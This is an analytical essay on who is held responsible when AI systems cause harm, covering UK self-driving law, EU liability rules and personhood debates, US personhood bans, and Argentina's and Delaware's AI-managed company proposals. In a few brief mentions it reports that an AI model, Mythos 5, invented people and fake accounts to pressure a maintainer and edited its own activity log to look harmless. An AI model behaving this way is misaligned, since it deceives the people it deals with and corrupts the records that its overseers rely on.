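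Whether the person in the seat is answerable for the car's driving therefore depends on the car's ability. If the car falls just short of the standard, its driver is answerable for every mistake, but if it is slightly better, the duty moves to a company. The car has no duties in either case. The standard concerns driving ability rather than moral reasoning. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) groups the draft principles under vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. A car without any ability to reason about ethics could pass if it reliably avoided hitting people, and a car that braked late would fail however well it reasoned about the value of human life.

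The Act wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because a test car that needs someone to watch it can't qualify as self-driving. Safety drivers are still drivers in law, so they remain a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures, in the period when these systems are least reliable.

Nobody can use the exemption yet. The government can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. When Lightwood announced a consultation on them, which ran until September 2026, he expected to put them before Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole scheme to be running in the second half of that year. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Restrictions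 on how companies may market automated vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

### Whether there was ever a gap

Some philosophers would say these laws work because there was never much of a gap to close. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices. If one doesn't fit a case, we can usually turn to another, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on changes. Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), where he asks those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they arise and why any that do should worry us.

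Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that a so-called responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. Either many individuals each contributed a little, or a group acted and we have to decide whether groups can be responsible. The Uber crash fits this account quite well, since it depended on a distracted operator, a poorly designed classifier and managers who had halved the crew. Sparrow's bomber fits less well, because the problem there is the machine's own choice.

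*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues most directly that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control when it happened. Matthias and Sparrow think it is unfair to blame people for what they can't control. The chapter gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver is responsible, despite having no control of the car at that moment, because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. Anyone who uses an autonomous car likewise knows that such cars sometimes hit people and chooses to take that risk, so the chapter names the occupant as the most obvious culprit.

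The rule in British law will be nearly the opposite, and it seems more sensible. The driver with epilepsy made the road more dangerous by driving. Someone who lets an authorised car take over is choosing a driver that should be at least as safe as a careful human, and probably safer than they are after a long day at work. We don't blame bus passengers when a bus hits a cyclist, even though they know this sometimes happens.

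The argument is far stronger against the company, which is in much the same position as Matthias's lift manufacturer. The company's managers know that some of their cars will kill people, and they go ahead and profit from the cars anyway.

But taking a risk knowingly isn't always wrong. Suppose an authorised car misreads the reflection on a wet road and kills a cyclist. The company had tested it properly, reported honestly to the government and met every condition, and its cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do. The car's insurer pays the victim's family under a 2018 Act, and the government suspends the cars while engineers correct the fault. Everyone who had a duty has done it. A human driver who killed the same cyclist through carelessness could have gone to prison for up to five years.

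The law has dealt with liability here, and with most of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call public accountability, but it hasn't identified anyone to blame. European Union product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of fault, doesn't identify anyone to blame either. A defender of the no-gap view can say that nobody is to blame because nobody did wrong, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van. That seems right about this crash, but it is less satisfying if we think of the car's mistake as careless driving, because then the driving was careless even though no person was.

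The chapter argues that even a real gap needn't trouble us much. We punish people partly to prevent more harm, which fixing the software can also do, and partly to affirm that the victim mattered, which we can do in other ways, such as holding a funeral. The point about prevention is strong, but families who have buried a relative often still want to know why it happened, and to hear it from someone who had a choice. The British Act can make a company's staff answer questions, but the questions come from the government. Giving victims' families a right to ask some of the questions would meet more of this need than a larger payment would.

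Schmitz and Bryson explain why the law keeps holding people and companies responsible. They argue that legal systems rely on actors who respond to penalties, and that people respond partly because they can suffer and don't want to spend their limited lives in jail. Strictly speaking, they think, an institution needs its members to respond to penalties, and suffering matters because that response depends on it. Air Canada can't suffer, but its managers can see that correcting a chatbot costs less than losing cases, so a payment of C$812.02 may be enough to make the company respond.

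### Who the public blames

Judges look for someone who can pay or obey an order, but the public may blame someone else. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and an automated car shared the driving and a pedestrian died. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, and when both had, they tended to blame the human more. Both made mistakes in the Uber crash, so Elish's crumple zone may describe public opinion as well as prosecutors' decisions.

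Companies seem to benefit too. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies about employers that discriminated against women in hiring. When an algorithm rather than a human had made the decisions, participants were less outraged and less willing to hold the company responsible or legally liable, even though the women missed out on the same jobs. This was mainly because participants didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced.

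Minjoo Joo (2024) found in three studies that the more people saw a mind in an AI, the more they blamed it, and there were signs that they blamed the company less. So a company may escape some blame if its AI looks thoughtful, because the AI seems to be at fault, as well as if it looks mindless, because nobody does.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people and found that many wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had done harm. The same people doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and they didn't want to let machines own the assets needed to pay a fine. These findings make Danaher's retribution gap seem quite realistic.

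All these studies used invented stories, and people may react differently when they know the victim or have to sit through the evidence. But the studies suggest that better moral reasoning could do harm, because a system that discusses right and wrong intelligently seems more like it has a mind, so people may be more inclined to blame it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that treating AI like a person helps the companies behind it escape blame.

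The defence that the AI acted on its own failed before judges in Germany and a tribunal member in Canada, whose job is to ignore the temptation to believe it. In the United States, juries decide many injury lawsuits. California can stop a company's lawyers from making this argument to jurors, who may still believe it anyway.

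## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and the laws that refuse AI personhood

Courts have held airlines, clinics and search companies responsible for their software, but a legislature could make the software itself liable. In February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to consider this. It was only a request, because Parliament generally can't propose European Union (EU) laws itself and the Commission can.

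Parliament's reasoning was close to Matthias's. Existing rules worked when a victim could trace a robot's act to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament thought these rules would fail once robots learned from their own experience in ways nobody could foresee, because victims might not be able to identify who should compensate them.

Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth option was to create a legal status "in the long run" for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". They would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

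Parliament was interested in autonomy, which it defined as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control. Its proposal resembles the capability view in that only the most advanced robots would qualify, but Parliament called autonomy a purely technological matter and set no test of whether a robot could tell right from wrong. It also assumed that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had to apply to robots' designers, because nobody could turn the laws into machine code. A warehouse robot that taught itself new routes might therefore qualify before a program that gave excellent ethical advice, especially because Parliament required "smart robots" to have some physical form.

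Autonomy in this sense is also hard to define. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) points out that one could describe even the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, as "taking decisions".

Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a robot's abilities, suggesting that the more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It added that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". So progress in robotics would make the trainer increasingly liable until, at some unspecified point, the robot became liable instead, and Parliament didn't explain what would justify the switch.

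### The open letter

In spring 2018 the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans and other experts sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including experts in robotics, law and ethics, and there were 257 by June. The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability when a self-learning robot did harm. They thought Parliament had overestimated what even the best robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

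The signatories underestimated how unpredictable machines would become. AI agents now do things that would have sounded like science fiction in 2018, such as inventing people to put pressure on a programmer. But the signatories were right that an unpredictable machine can still have an obvious owner. In this case, it was always clear who had built Mythos 5 and who was running the test.

They also argued that none of the existing legal models would fit. If robots had the status of human beings, they would gain human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans. If they had the status of companies, people would still have to represent and direct them. They also rejected a third model, the trust. Pagallo's *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018) discusses all three.

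The argument about human rights is weak. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that it was circular because it assumed that only humans could have such rights. Parliament also hadn't proposed human rights for robots, and a legal person can have duties with few rights or none, as O'Keefe and colleagues' "legal actors" would. The argument about companies is better. Bhargava and Velasquez later made a similar point, that a company can act only through its members, and the argument explains why a robot couldn't borrow a company's legal status. But Parliament had asked about creating a new status, and showing that the existing ones don't fit doesn't rule that out.

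Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who hadn't signed the letter, also objected to electronic personhood. She said that cats make autonomous decisions too, yet nobody holds a cat legally responsible, and that personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. A manufacturer that can pass its liability to its product has less reason to make the product safe.

### A legal person with no money

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had developed this worry in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person whenever it liked. They argue that legal personality is a useful fiction, which lawmakers have given to companies, rivers and international organisations. They also think lawmakers can split it up, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* does. They judge the new status by whether it would help or harm the people the law already protects.

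They use the International Tin Council as a warning. A group of states set it up as a separate legal person, and it ran up large debts while trying to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s, the Council couldn't pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court held that their contracts were with the Council, which left them with a claim against a legal person that had no money.

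Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots, each an electronic person with €50,000 in its own account. One of them knocks down a cyclist, whose injuries cost €800,000. The cyclist collects €50,000, which bankrupts the robot, and the company keeps the fleet's earnings. If the law held the company liable, the company would owe the remaining €750,000.

People have tried this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York pedestrian hit by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay what it owes, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant note that courts do so rarely and unpredictably. If nobody controls a robot any longer, there might be no one else to hold liable.

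This argument reaches the same conclusion as the personhood argument but relies much less on what robots are like. A robot that understood well why it is wrong to hurt cyclists might hit fewer of them, but it would still have only €50,000 to compensate those it did hit. However, the problem is partly a lack of funding. Lawmakers let people limit their liability through companies because companies are useful, and they reduce the harm by requiring insurance. They could require robots to be insured too. They could also limit liability without creating electronic persons. Another option on Parliament's list would have done this for makers and owners who paid into a fund.

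### The expert group's dilemma

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered the funding question in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The group reasoned that whoever bears civil liability must have assets, because civil liability is a liability to pay. It then imagined a self-driving car that was liable for its own accidents.

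Someone would have to insure the car or give it money. If that money didn't cover a victim's losses, the victim would try to sue whoever benefited from the car, and the courts would again have to decide whether that person or company was liable. If it did cover them, the victim would be no better off than under existing law, and the car's legal personality would be "a mere formality". The group concluded that the status was unnecessary because harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing people or companies. Where the law can't do so, the group thought new laws aimed at individuals would work better than creating a new kind of legal person.

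This argument about compensation is hard to rebut, but accountability also includes the question of who deserves blame when Sparrow's aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, which the argument doesn't address. The group stressed that it was looking only at liability, and it took no position on whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

Instead of giving machines legal personality, the group proposed that whoever controls and benefits from a risky technology, such as a delivery robot on a public street, should pay for the harm it does regardless of fault. It also proposed that someone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human assistant should be liable for it as they would be for the assistant. This would avoid O'Keefe's problem that an employer is liable only if the employee broke a duty. The law would at first judge the machine by the standard it applies to human assistants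 and, once machines outperform people, by comparison with similar technology that the user could be expected to have chosen.

Suppose doctors miss five tumours in every hundred, a hospital's program misses three, and a similar program that the hospital could reasonably have bought misses one. The hospital has done well by the human standard, but under the group's standard it might have to pay a patient whose tumour the better program would have caught.

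The same rule could apply to moral judgement. A firm whose AI agent deceived a stranger might be liable for using that model when a better-behaved one was available. Improvements in AI would then make accountability stricter for the firm, without making the agent itself liable.

### Parliament draws back

Parliament came to agree with the group in October 2020, when it adopted its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament now said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. It accepted that tracing a particular harm to a human decision might be impossible in practice. But it said such harm nearly always resulted from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, so the law could hold liable the people who created, maintained or controlled the risk. For high-risk systems, it wanted operators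 to pay whether or not they were at fault.

Parliament had therefore kept its 2017 diagnosis but changed the remedy. This seems right, because the difficulty of tracing a mistake that nobody can trace is a reason to stop requiring victims to do it, rather than a reason to make them claim against a machine.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was more modest still. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI to do harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Victims would generally still have had to show that someone was at fault.

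The Commission withdrew even this proposal. It announced its plan to do so in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

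### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that left people arguing about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or online.

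Suppose an insulin-dosing app miscalculates a patient's dose after an update, and the patient ends up in hospital. The app's maker has to pay if the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if its engineers were careful. If the maker is based outside the EU, the patient can claim from the importer or the maker's EU representative, and in some cases from the firm that stored and shipped the product or the shop that sold it. Someone who substantially alters a product takes on the maker's liability.

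The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But a court can presume the app was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is probably right.

The directive addresses Matthias's problem. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. The expert group had wanted to abolish it for new digital technologies.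 While it remains available, some people harmed by learning machines will get no compensation from the manufacturer.

The larger gaps concern the kind of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except property or data used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Matthias's executive, who lost money because a lift was stuck, would have no claim under it. Neither would Moffatt, if Air Canada's chatbot had given the same bad advice in Paris, or a woman whom a hiring program rejected because of her sex. They would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on negligence or discrimination.

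A business that merely uses a defective AI system isn't liable under the directive either, and free software developed and shared outside commercial activity is exempt. So if a volunteer's free program hurts someone who installed it, there may be no manufacturer to sue.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to help with some of this. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* gives discrimination as an example. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, a study Parliament published in July 2025 concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and called for a separate law under which victims wouldn't have to prove fault. These proposals differ over which humans and companies should pay, and when, but none of them brings back the electronic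 person.

### Four American states

Some American states have gone further and banned AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre, who fear that giving AI rights would lead to a loss of human control, count at least four. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) identifies them as Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and AI was not its main target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under the law, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Paul, Weiss' *The Personhood Predicament* lists Tennessee's law, Public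 Chapter No. 781, alongside Utah's.

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, and the newer ones are mainly about AI. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 was still pending that June and wasn't among the laws AI Frontiers counted in September. Like bills in Missouri and Wisconsin, it would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and stop them from marrying, owning property, holding office in a company or bearing responsibility for harm.

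None of the four laws makes an exception for an AI that reasons well. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, wouldn't want one because he believes that only humans are made in God's image. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. This is an unusually strict version of premise 3 of the personhood argument, since on this view no improvement in an AI's reasoning could ever count. The religious position is coherent, but as a basis for a liability law it would also rule out legal personhood for companies, which Ohio lets people sue.

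The Ohio bill's statement that AI isn't sentient has a similar problem. A legislature can decide who may own property, but not what is conscious. It doesn't need to settle that question to refuse AI personhood, as the expert group showed by rejecting legal personality without taking a view on consciousness.

A better reason for the bans is to stop companies from using AI personhood to evade responsibility, which SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports as a worry among lawmakers and legal experts. A law that only denies AI personhood blocks that route but doesn't make anyone else responsible, so victims in Idaho still depend on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. The bans change little for now, since no AI system has legal personality in the United States. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising it on their own initiative.

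AI Frontiers objects that the bans may remove a useful tool. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them to account. Such a system might obey the law to keep its property, though AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody knows whether these incentives would work.

Legislatures can repeal such laws, though often slowly, so The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it objects that they close the question permanently. In practice the bans reserve the decision for legislators, which seems reasonable for a change that could let large companies escape their debts. It would be even more reasonable if legislators stated in the laws what evidence might change their minds.

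### An option left open in England and Wales

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, was more open to AI personhood in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law. It was concerned about cases where an AI system does harm and no person or company is liable. At the end of the paper, it raised what it called the potentially radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that people could sue the systems themselves. It also recognised the risk that developers would use such systems to protect themselves from liability.

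The Law Commission didn't recommend the change, and thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it. Progress in AI could therefore change the answer, unlike in Idaho. But the paper concentrates on how autonomous and adaptive AI systems are, much as the European Parliament did in 2017, and a system can become more autonomous without getting better at telling right from wrong. List's proposed licence, which would require an AI to make moral judgements and act on them, comes much closer than any of these laws or official proposals to making legal status depend on moral reasoning.

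## AI-managed companies in Argentina and Delaware

A legislature can refuse to make an AI system a legal person and still let it run a company, which is one. Companies own property, sign contracts and go to court, so an AI in charge of a company could do all of this in the company's name. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) describes something close to this at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. If Luna cheated a supplier, the supplier could presumably sue the business that put Luna in charge, as Moffatt could sue Air Canada.

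In 2026, Argentina's government and a group of officials in Delaware each proposed a new kind of company designed for AI managers like Luna. These proposals come closer to giving an AI formal responsibility than the electronic person did, although in Delaware's version the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the bill would create the "non-human corporation", a company run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and it could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. To attract technology firms to Buenos Aires, the government also promises low corporate taxes and no regulation of AI itself.

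The bill still requires several humans, even for its most autonomous kind of company. This kind exists as an entry on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and is modelled on organisations whose rules run as software. It needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter, a human who helps set the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It also needs a human compliance officer where rules against money laundering apply. Legal commentators add that a director who configures or supervises the AI remains answerable for what it does.

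Suppose such a company runs cargo drones, and three years after it opens, one of them drops a crate on a farm worker. The promoter may reply that this obligation didn't exist when the company was formed. The representative signed the hangar lease but had nothing to do with the flight. A director who had set up the drone's software might be answerable, but a company without shareholders might not have such a director. The worker could be left with only whatever money the company has. A representative who signs whatever the software decides could become a moral crumple zone, like Vasquez in the Uber car.

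Milei has compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company whose ordinary investors could lose only what they had put in. The comparison suggests the usual case for limited liability, which is that it gets people to fund risky voyages most would refuse if they could lose their homes as well as their stake. Milei also argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would deal with a named entity instead of software with no clear status under existing law.

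The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered that the Dutch East India Company's most consequential act was burning down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. Harari fears that Buenos Aires will become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the site. He also argues that removing the accountable human creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. This slightly overstates what company law achieves, since it has always left some victims unpaid. But it has also left people in charge who can go to prison, and Harari is right that an AI manager can't.

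Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This objection seems weaker, because lawmakers gave companies legal standing for convenience, not because companies deserved it.

The bill's most original feature is that it would allow companies with no shareholders, and the case for limited liability is weakest for these companies. Limited liability encourages people to invest, but a company without shareholders has few investors. There may also be nobody who loses money when the company is fined. A fine would then deter only if the AI itself cared about the company's money, which the bill doesn't appear to require.

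At the start of July 2026 the bill was still before Congress, and it was unclear whether it would pass as drafted.

### Who could start an AI company in Delaware

Under Delaware's proposal, an AI-managed company would always have an owner. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America, are incorporated in Delaware, so changes to its company law matter well outside the state. Its legislators asked the state's AI Commission to draft a bill. One of them, Senator Stephanie Hansen, said in Delaware News, a state government site, that testing AI in corporate governance would put Delaware ahead of other states.

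The draft that followed, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC "without routine human supervision", and the company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state waives some of its rules. Applicants would list the rules they wanted waived, but the state's criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

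Only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply, and it would become the AIC's single member, or owner. The applicant would have to explain the risks to customers and strangers, describe how it would wind down the test, and swear that it could switch the agent off. A committee with ten voting members would normally decide within 30 days. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of the others. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court also have votes, but each can send someone else.

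Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or refuse an applicant. The Chief Justice's role is slightly uncomfortable, because disputes about an AIC's transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court, which the Chief Justice heads.

The committee has to judge whether the applicant understands what it is testing and can protect the people it deals with if the test fails. It doesn't have to judge whether the agent can tell right from wrong or even reliably obeys the law. List would license an AI either because it was fit to be held responsible or because someone else had agreed to answer for it. Delaware's criteria resemble the second option, except that the party answering for the AI has a liability shield.

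Applicants must disclose their own criminal convictions, lawsuits and regulatory penalties, and those of their key staff. The draft does not require them to disclose a similar record for the agent. An applicant could therefore propose a model with a history like Mythos 5's without having to mention the fake accounts, unless the committee added a question about this to its form.

### Capital, records and the power to suspend

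The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and at least that amount must be in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The draft lets an AIC buy insurance but doesn't require it.

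The agent must record every action it takes and sign the record. Such a log is only as reliable as whoever keeps it, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A separate retention rule in the draft is a better safeguard. For at least two years after leaving the sandbox, the member must keep the records that it and the AIC produce in the ordinary course of business, and "record" includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. But some people with claims against a dissolved AIC would have up to three years to sue, so the member could lawfully destroy the records before the case began.

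Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the liability shield applies, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test, when the test will end, and where to complain. The draft defines the people an AIC may deal with as "entities" and says that an individual isn't one. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell flour to a bakery company but not bread to an individual. This may be a drafting error. If it isn't, it would protect consumers quite well. But a warning doesn't help someone who never dealt with the company, such as a pedestrian hit by its van.

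The Secretary of State or a delegate could suspend an AIC immediately and order its dissolution if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its member had broken the law, gone beyond the approved test, or harmed the state's interests, or to suspect that the member was about to do so. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court. Creditors could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital.

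The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test at most 24. The Act itself would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

Most of what officials learned in that time would stay secret. The records they collected would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, as Quinn notes, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. Officials could still share records with other regulators and grand juries, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. In Bovens's terms, an AIC would have a forum that could question it and close it down. But the public would find it much harder to tell whether that forum was doing its job, particularly because no court could review the committee's decisions. The need to protect applicants' trade secrets hardly explains why complaints about an AIC should be confidential.

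### What the law would presume the agent knew

The most original clause in Delaware's draft covers what the software agent knows and intends. English prosecutors had to look for the ferry company's guilt in the mind of a senior manager, but under this clause a court would presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily careful human could have foreseen.

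Suppose an AIC sells a used generator without mentioning that the model has been recalled. If the recall notice was in the agent's training data, the company can't easily claim ignorance, even if the agent never thought of the notice. A human dealer who had once skimmed it might be excused for forgetting.

Better reasoning would therefore have a direct legal effect. A more capable agent can derive more facts from what it has learned, so the law would presume that it knew more, making it harder for the company to defend itself. This is one of very few rules anywhere that tie accountability to an AI's abilities, but it makes the company easier to hold liable, not the agent, which has no assets to pay with.

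The presumption about intention has a different limit. It covers only consequences a careful person could have foreseen, so it wouldn't help much with Matthias's lift, which failed in a way nobody could have predicted.

The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager. This lets the rules about knowledge apply to software. The definition is a much smaller step than the one Idaho has banned, but a legislator there would probably still object to the wording.

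### The argument over the shield

John Nay, who founded the AI compliance company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, make the public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI agents will trade on their own whether or not lawmakers are ready. Nay had argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI from running a company without humans. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect such businesses to move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, if the United States doesn't offer them a careful legal framework. They say that giving these businesses a legal identity would create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They add that people also distrusted the modern corporation when it was new.

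The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both of them have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox, and Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework. The state also has an interest, because it collects more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from companies that have their legal home there, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. These interests are a reason to check their argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

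The claim about a defined target is only partly right. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, said that AI agents already make transactions with no clear party to hold accountable if something goes wrong. He gave the example of Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to its trading platforms. But if one of those agents harmed a customer, the customer would know to sue the bank. Courts have repeatedly held that whoever uses an AI system is responsible for it. For systems with an owner, the AIC would replace a defendant whose assets are all at risk with one that can lose only what its owner has put in.

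The argument works better for agents that nobody owns, such as the self-funding executor. The builder that executor did not pay would be much better off if it had a registered name and some money in a bank account. But anyone who wants to run an anonymous agent from an offshore server is unlikely to apply in Delaware and deposit capital, so the sandbox would mostly attract organisations that the law can already reach.

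John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. He compared it with any limited liability company, which people form so that they aren't automatically liable for its debts. When asked, he conceded that an AIC could run something as dangerous as a small nuclear power plant, but he didn't think any company would do it.

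The comparison with ordinary companies overlooks that limited liability is meant to protect investors, not the people who do the harm. When a company's van driver carelessly runs someone over, the driver is personally liable, though the owners are not. Managers who commit fraud are also liable and may go to prison. In an AI-managed company, the AI agent is often what causes the harm, so once the company's money runs out there may be no other wrongdoer to pursue.

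The shield has exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful" violation of the law, which the draft defines broadly enough to include violations the member should have known about. It is also liable if it let the company do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. And the draft doesn't stop other laws from holding the member liable for its own conduct, so a member that carelessly chose a dangerous agent might be liable for that choice.

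But suppose an AIC's agent invents several satisfied customers to win a contract, as Mythos 5 invented people to win over a maintainer. The member didn't use the company for fraud, and may have had no reason to suspect any. The defrauded customer can sue the AIC, but the exceptions probably wouldn't make anyone else liable.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's involvement. He worried that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and he warned that the investigation might lead to a federal law restricting what states can do with AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at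 Berkeley, similarly complained that the liability shield looked too generous and that nobody had properly justified it.

Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, and legislators don't expect to consider it before 2027.

### A $60,000 precaution

Numbers make the harm from a generous shield easier to see. Suppose an AIC stores lithium batteries in a rented warehouse next to a block of flats. Each year there is a 2% chance of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to the flats. A better sprinkler system would cost $60,000 a year and cut that chance to 1%. The company can lose either $10 million or only $1 million, depending on its capital.

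| | $10 million to lose | $1 million to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without sprinklers | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with sprinklers | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Saved by the sprinklers | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the sprinklers | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The new sprinklers are worth buying for society because they cost $60,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected damage. A company that has to pay for all the damage will buy them. But a company with only $1 million to lose would reduce its own expected losses by just $10,000, because the people in the flats bear the rest of the damage. If it cares only about profit, it will keep the old sprinklers.

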